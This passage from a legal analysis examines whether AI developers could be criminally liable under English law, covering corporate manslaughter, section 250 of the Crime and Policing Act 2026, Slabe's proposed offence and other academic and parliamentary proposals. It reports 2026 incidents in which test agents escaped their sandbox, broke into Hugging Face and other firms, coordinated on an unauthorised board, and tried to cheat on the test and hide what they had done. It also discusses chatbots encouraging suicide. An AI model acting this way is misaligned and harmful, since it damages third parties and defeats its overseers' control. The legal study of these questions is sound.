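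Prosecutors could also rely on *R v Evans* (2009), in which a woman supplied heroin to her half-sister, who injected it herself. The court upheld the supplier's manslaughter conviction because she had helped to create a danger to life and then failed to get help when she should have recognised the danger. A developer might be in a comparable position if its systems flagged a user as suicidal and it did nothing.

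Prosecutors would still need to show that intervening would have kept the user alive. Their guidance calls for particular care over alleged failures to prevent self-harm. If the failings took place over a period, it requires prosecutors to study the timeline closely to establish when the breach became gross and whether action at that point would have prevented the death. Chat logs would provide an unusually detailed timeline, but they could not show what the user would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation or directed him to a helpline.

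A conviction is less likely if a user kills someone else with a model's help, for instance by asking it how to poison a colleague. English negligence law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's deliberate crime, so the developer may have owed the victim no duty. The killer's free and deliberate decision would also normally break the chain of causation. The prosecution's case would be strongest if staff had read the user's threats, knew who the target was and left the account open. Even then, the prosecution would be asking the court to extend the law on both duty and causation.

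### Deaths and companies outside the Act's reach

If the hospital's doctors had managed with paper records and every patient had survived, there would be no corporate manslaughter, no matter how reckless the test was or how many operations the hospital cancelled. Prosecutors could still consider a charge under section 3 of the 1974 Act, which does not require proof of injury.

Under section 28, the fatal harm must also occur in the United Kingdom or its territorial sea, on a UK-registered ship, on a British-controlled aircraft or hovercraft, or at certain offshore installations. The Act therefore covers a patient killed in Leeds by a system tested in San Francisco, but it does not cover a death in Lyon, even if the system was tested in London. The Crown Prosecution Service notes that the Act may be narrower than the common law in this respect.

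Many leading AI developers are American. The Act covers foreign companies, but bringing one to court is hard. Nobody can arrest or extradite a company, so prosecutors would have to serve proceedings on it, obtain its internal records from abroad and, after a conviction, find assets to pay the fine. Charging a British subsidiary instead would help only if the subsidiary itself owed the duty and committed a gross breach, which would not be true of a London sales office that had no part in the test. Even if a subsidiary were convicted, judges would normally consider only its own resources when sentencing, and would take account of its parent's only in exceptional circumstances.

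### Does section 250 offer another route?

Since 29 June 2026 prosecutors have had a second way to attribute crimes to companies. According to Red Lion Chambers' *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026), section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes an organisation guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits within the "actual or apparent scope" of their authority. The organisation need not have authorised the crime itself. According to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025), it is enough that the manager was authorised to do that type of act, and approving a test would fit that description. Having reasonable procedures to prevent the offence is not a defence for the company.

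Lawyers at Kingsley Napley argue that a company could now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter if one of its senior managers was. Travers Smith's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes the same argument and adds that this route would attract prosecutors because they would not need to prove that the organisation's management arrangements were grossly deficient.

Prosecutors would still need to prove the crime against an individual, however. In the hypothetical, they would have to show that the chief executive personally owed the patient a duty, and that a reasonable person in her position would have foreseen a serious and obvious risk of death. A memo that warned of hacking but not of danger to life might not be enough.

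Neither firm deals with section 20 of the 2007 Act, which abolished gross negligence manslaughter "in its application to corporations". The section's explanatory notes add that future prosecutions for corporate manslaughter will fall under the 2007 Act. Clyde & Co describes section 250 as "parasitic", meaning that it attributes existing offences. If a corporation cannot commit gross negligence manslaughter, section 250 may have no offence to attribute.

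The UK Parliament notes say the clause repeals parts of an earlier statute on economic crime, and do not mention the 2007 Act. Courts are reluctant to find that Parliament has repealed a law without saying so. Such a finding here would also let prosecutors avoid the senior management test and the need for the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent.

The opposing argument relies on the wording of section 250, which covers any offence that a senior manager commits. Gross negligence manslaughter is still an offence for individuals, and section 250 creates a new statutory liability, whereas section 20 ended one at common law. Section 250(2) gives this reading some support. It exempts the organisation if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the organisation would not have committed the offence if the conduct had been its own. The second condition applies only to overseas conduct, which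 could imply that it does not matter for conduct in the UK. Travers Smith thinks the section could in principle reach offences that companies could not traditionally commit. McNeill, discussing the Bill, was more doubtful. He noted that courts have repeatedly held that only natural persons can commit crimes such as dangerous driving, though he saw some risk to companies unless Parliament clarified the drafting.

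The point is unsettled. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported in May that prosecutors had brought no cases under the equivalent rule for economic crimes, which took effect in December 2023. In July, Red Lion Chambers noted that the appellate courts had yet to interpret "senior manager" or "scope of authority". Companies seem to have the better argument, because a court can give effect to both Acts by limiting section 250 to offences that a corporation can commit.

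The exception for overseas conduct might protect an American developer anyway. If its executives did everything in California, all of their conduct took place abroad. Because of section 20, the company would not have committed gross negligence manslaughter had that conduct been its own. Both conditions for the exception would then be met, unless the court treated the agent's intrusion into the English network as part of the executives' conduct. O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) warns foreign businesses that the requirement for all the conduct to be abroad may be hard to meet.

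Section 20 is not an obstacle in Scotland because, according to the explanatory notes, it leaves the Scottish common-law offence of culpable homicide unaffected. Section 250 also applies to offences under Scots law. If the agent had disabled a hospital in Glasgow, prosecutors there could try to attribute an executive's culpable homicide to the company.

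## Proposals to make AI developers criminally liable

No published proposal for AI appears to take the 2007 Act as its template. Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and now a research fellow at ERA Cambridge, comes closest to citing it. He mentions that courts convict companies of manslaughter, but he models his AI offence on a different British crime, failure to prevent fraud. Other writers don't use the Act's wording but share its idea that an organisation can be at fault.

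### The 2026 intrusions and Slabe's offence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents internally with reduced safeguards. The agents escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. They were trying to cheat on the test and hide what they had done. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed at the time, and a fourth by early September. Meta made a similar disclosure in August.

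Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that these incidents exposed a gap in the law. A person who did what the agents did would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and Slabe finds no offence that squarely fits. Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage rather than sue, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. He also cites legal researchers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws in the US arguably did not require anyone to report the incident.

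Slabe's template is section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe replaces the fraudster with an AI system. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The system need not have known or intended anything.
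2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use, so a company could not escape because it was only running a test.

The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe calls this a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and he puts the burden on the company because it holds the evidence.

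| | Corporate manslaughter | Failure to prevent fraud | Slabe's offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm or wrong | A death | Fraud by an associated person | Harm by an AI system above a set threshold |
| Fault | Gross breach of a duty of care, with senior management's part substantial | No reasonable prevention procedures | No reasonable precautions or due diligence |
| Who proves it | The prosecution must prove fault | The organisation must prove it had procedures | The company must prove it took precautions |
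| Penalty | Unlimited fine, remedial and publicity orders | Unlimited fine | Not specified |

The offence covers harm without a death because the incidents that prompted it killed nobody. In the hypothetical case of the agent that disables a hospital network, prosecutors would not have to prove that the shutdown killed a particular patient if the statute counted the shutdown itself as serious enough harm. They also would not have to establish a duty of care, a gross breach or the role of senior management. The developer would have to explain why it was reasonable to connect the agent to the internet against its own engineers' advice.

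Slabe leaves some of the drafting open. His first element requires the AI system to have "caused" the harm, but the defence he proposes refers to systems that materially assist or encourage it. The difference matters if a chatbot helps a user to plan a murder. He does not say how high the threshold should be, or whether it would cover financial losses. A company that deploys a model bought from someone else seems to fall outside the offence, since the defendant must have both developed and deployed the system.

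Before turning to AI, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences as a policy adviser in Australia. Employers whose negligence caused a death at work could face fines in the tens of millions, and their officers up to 25 years in prison. His proposed AI offence would apply only to companies. He expects few convictions and says the aim is to change how the industry behaves.

### Does the law need a guilty human?

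Describing the general rules for attributing crimes to companies, Slabe says that American and English law both require "a human actor with a mens rea", or guilty mind, before a company can be criminally liable. In the United States, a company is liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. In England, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 attributes senior managers' crimes to the company.

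The claim is too broad, because the 2007 Act does not require any individual, including the senior managers who contributed to the breach, to be guilty of a crime.

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is another exception, and it resembles Slabe's offence more closely. It requires neither a guilty mind nor an injury, and section 40 makes the employer prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. British law therefore already has something like Slabe's offence for risks to people's health and safety. His proposal would mainly extend the law to cover harm to computer systems, data and perhaps money, the kind of harm the 2026 intrusions caused.

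His claim is stronger in the United States, which has no federal equivalent of the 2007 Act. Even there, Slabe points to two Supreme Court cases, *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), which upheld convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they had committed or known of the violation. He also cites the federal crime of wilfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, which was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024.

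### Treating the AI's conduct as the company's own

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would extend the existing American rule instead of creating a new offence. He argues that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law should treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as it treats an employee's. Weigend explains in *Forms of Robot Liability* that by control Diamantis means the power to design an algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or shut it off. Diamantis thinks control alone would make too many companies liable, so he also requires benefit.

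Both conditions seem to fit the OpenAI intrusion, since the company ran the agents and wanted the test results. The mental element is harder to establish. According to Slabe, Diamantis would let courts infer a culpable state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove, and that under a rule of attribution, the quality of the company's safeguards would not matter. A very careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one if their systems did the same thing.

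To avoid that result, Weigend would add to Diamantis's two conditions a requirement to prove that the company was at least negligent in designing, training or supervising the system, and that proper diligence could have prevented the harm. He bases this on the theory that a company can be guilty because it organises itself badly. His proposal is the closest in substance to corporate manslaughter of the academic proposals, although it requires only negligence and is not limited to deaths. He would reserve the offence for cases in which nobody can trace the malfunction to a particular person, since ordinary corporate liability can cover the others.

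"Systems intentionality", an Australian theory developed by the legal scholar Elise Bant, offers another way to find a corporate state of mind. It holds that a company's systems, policies and practices show what it intends. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the theory to developers of AI agents that commit crimes by hiring people through online job platforms, sometimes without telling them what the work is for. It examines four possible defendants (the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker) in five scenarios. Only one of the 20 combinations has a clearly guilty defendant, a user who deliberately orders a crime.

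Krook would let courts find a developer reckless if it had a poor safety culture, no safety standards and no process for testing its products. He draws on a 2024 Australian case, *Productivity Partners v ACCC*, in which judges attributed the results of a company's system to the company. He accepts that applying the idea to AI developers would require changes to civil and criminal law, and he does not propose a penalty.

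Under the 2007 Act, jurors can consider an organisation's attitudes, policies and systems when deciding how serious a breach was. Krook would use much of the same evidence to prove recklessness or intention, so his approach could support convictions for crimes other than causing death. It would also be easier to abuse, because a company with sloppy testing may have failed to think about a danger, while recklessness in English law normally requires awareness of the risk.

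Krook does not name the 2007 Act. He says British law assesses corporate crime by the acts and mental states of senior people, a description that omits corporate manslaughter. His finding that a developer would usually escape liability is therefore too pessimistic for cases where an AI agent kills someone.

### The chatbot offences that Parliament rejected

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords added new offences to the Crime and Policing Bill against the government's wishes. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's safety online, had proposed them. She told the House that the police had no perpetrator to pursue when a chatbot harmed a child, because they did not recognise a chatbot as a person (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Earlier that month peers had met Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself after a Character.AI chatbot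 encouraged him to. Kidron also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a violent attack.

Text in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* made it a crime to create or supply a chatbot that produced certain content. For all users, this included illegal content and tactics or targets for terrorism or violence. For children, it also included content designed to coercively prolong their use of the chatbot or likely to mislead them into thinking it was human. Failing to assess these risks properly, or to reduce them, was a separate crime. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine, or both.

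These offences had little in common with corporate manslaughter. Prosecutors would not have had to prove a death or even an injury. The main clauses stated no mental element and no general defence of reasonable care, though English courts often presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind. The 2007 Act excludes personal liability, whereas the amendments would have imposed it on senior technology executives. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed this change, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*.

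The House of Commons rejected the offences. On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 not to insist on them, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April without them. The Act gives ministers a power to extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to illegal content from chatbots. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have already put draft regulations before Parliament.

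The Home Office minister Lord Hanson, giving the government's reasons in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), said the offences would duplicate the Online Safety Act, leave companies unsure how to comply and risk catching people who acted in good faith. He also said the offences would be much less effective against overseas services than Ofcom, the communications regulator.

The point about uncertainty is persuasive, because any general-purpose chatbot might occasionally produce something on Kidron's list. The point about overseas companies is weaker. Foreign developers are difficult to bring to trial, but one of the rejected amendments would have let Ofcom ask a court to disrupt a chatbot's service in the UK if its provider committed an offence. Kidron complained that the substitute offered a process and gave families nowhere to turn in the meantime.

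### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Prosecutors in Florida are trying to use existing law against OpenAI. After a mass shooting at Florida State University, they issued criminal subpoenas to the company and began investigating whether it was criminally liable for information that ChatGPT gave the gunman. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that if the chatbot were a person, it would face a charge as a principal in first-degree murder. The matter was still under investigation in June 2026, when the law firm RPC published *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

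Uthmeier's comparison does not establish the human intent that the charge would normally require. According to Just Security, a legal analysis site, an American court will convict someone as an accomplice only if they consciously and culpably took part in the crime. Passive involvement or mere knowledge is not enough. Unless an employee knowingly helped the gunman, prosecutors would need a court to accept something like Diamantis's theory and infer intent from a chatbot's answers. They could more easily argue criminal negligence if the company had ignored clear warnings about this user, but that would be a less serious charge than murder.

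### A precedent from self-driving cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already imposes a narrower form of criminal liability on companies responsible for one kind of AI, self-driving vehicles. Under section 24, these companies can commit an offence by giving the authorities false safety information or withholding information. Section 25 creates an aggravated offence, with a heavier penalty, if someone is killed or seriously injured.

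Like corporate manslaughter, the aggravated offence treats a company's wrongdoing as worse when someone dies. But the underlying wrong is deceiving a regulator, which is easier to define than running a company badly. Prosecutors can also act before anyone is hurt. The approach depends on a regulator having a legal right to the information, so Parliament would have to say what developers must disclose before it could create a similar offence for general-purpose AI.

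### Strict civil liability as an alternative

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would rely on compensation claims. American developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, as Lawfare points out, so victims can sue if they can prove negligence. Weil would remove the need to prove it. He compares developing the most advanced AI to keeping a wild animal, whose owner is liable for any damage it causes, however careful the owner was. Under his approach, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation even if OpenAI's test environment had been as secure as possible.

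The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill that applies the same principle to catastrophic harm. The institute argues that reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger and that a small number of companies profit from creating it. Under the bill, following industry practice would not be a defence.

Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability as a way of compensating victims but rejects it for the criminal offence he proposes. He argues that a conviction condemns the defendant and would mean less if courts convicted companies that could prove they had done everything right. He also thinks civil claims are not enough, because the victim may prefer not to sue, as Hugging Face did, and because courts do not declare that anyone did wrong when they award damages. The two approaches are compatible, since victims could be compensated under strict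 liability in every case and prosecution could be reserved for companies that took too little care.

### Would criminal liability make developers safer?

The most obvious weakness is the size of the fines. The usual range for corporate manslaughter ends at £20 million, and no court appears to have imposed more than £2 million. A developer with billions in revenue could treat such fines as a cost of doing business. Slabe does not propose a level of fine, relying instead on damage to reputations and careers, and on court orders to withdraw a model or put the company under supervision. Withdrawing a profitable model would hurt a developer far more than a £20 million fine, but a judge would need expert help to decide when the model was safe to release again. Prison for executives, as Kidron proposed, would be harder for a rich company to absorb than a fine.

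A second objection is that punishment comes too late. If an AI system helped cause a disaster that killed thousands of people, a conviction years later would do little for anyone, and the company might no longer exist. Damages have the same problem. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the short summary of the model bill, itself warns of harm on a scale that no victim or insurer could absorb.

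The best reply is to act on smaller incidents. Slabe's offence could apply to an intrusion that did limited damage, long before a similar failure reached a hospital or power grid. Weil has proposed a civil version, in which courts would award punitive damages for limited harm that could easily have been catastrophic. Corporate manslaughter is poorly suited to this purpose because it requires a death.

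Criminal liability could also discourage companies from looking for dangers or admitting to them. Much of what the public knows about the 2026 intrusions came from the companies themselves. Anthropic found its first three only by going back and checking. If such a review could lead to a prosecution, lawyers might advise companies not to do one or not to publish the results.

Slabe's reversed burden of proof partly answers this. A developer that never tested its system would struggle to prove due diligence, whereas under the 2007 Act a lack of records can make prosecution harder. But his defence would not help a company that found a danger, went ahead anyway and now has to decide whether to tell anyone. Mandatory reporting, with penalties for concealment like those for self-driving vehicles, would address that case more directly. Lower sentences for companies that report promptly would also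 help.

The last objection is that fear of prosecution would hold back useful technology. Weigend thinks strict criminal liability would have this effect, and notes that developers already have commercial reasons to control their risks. Slabe agrees that the law should not punish careful companies. He says that AI, unlike the transport of nuclear waste, has many beneficial uses that society would lose if developers became too cautious. He believes that a responsible company would have little to worry about under the offence he proposes.

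That is probably too optimistic, because nobody has settled what precautions are reasonable for an AI agent. A company could spend heavily on safety and still be unable to predict whether a jury would accept its defence. The government reduced a similar uncertainty about fraud by publishing guidance on prevention procedures before section 199 took effect, and Slabe's proposed offence would need equivalent guidance for AI. The 2007 Act is less likely to deter careful developers because it punishes only gross breaches, but that threshold would also let many merely negligent developers escape conviction.
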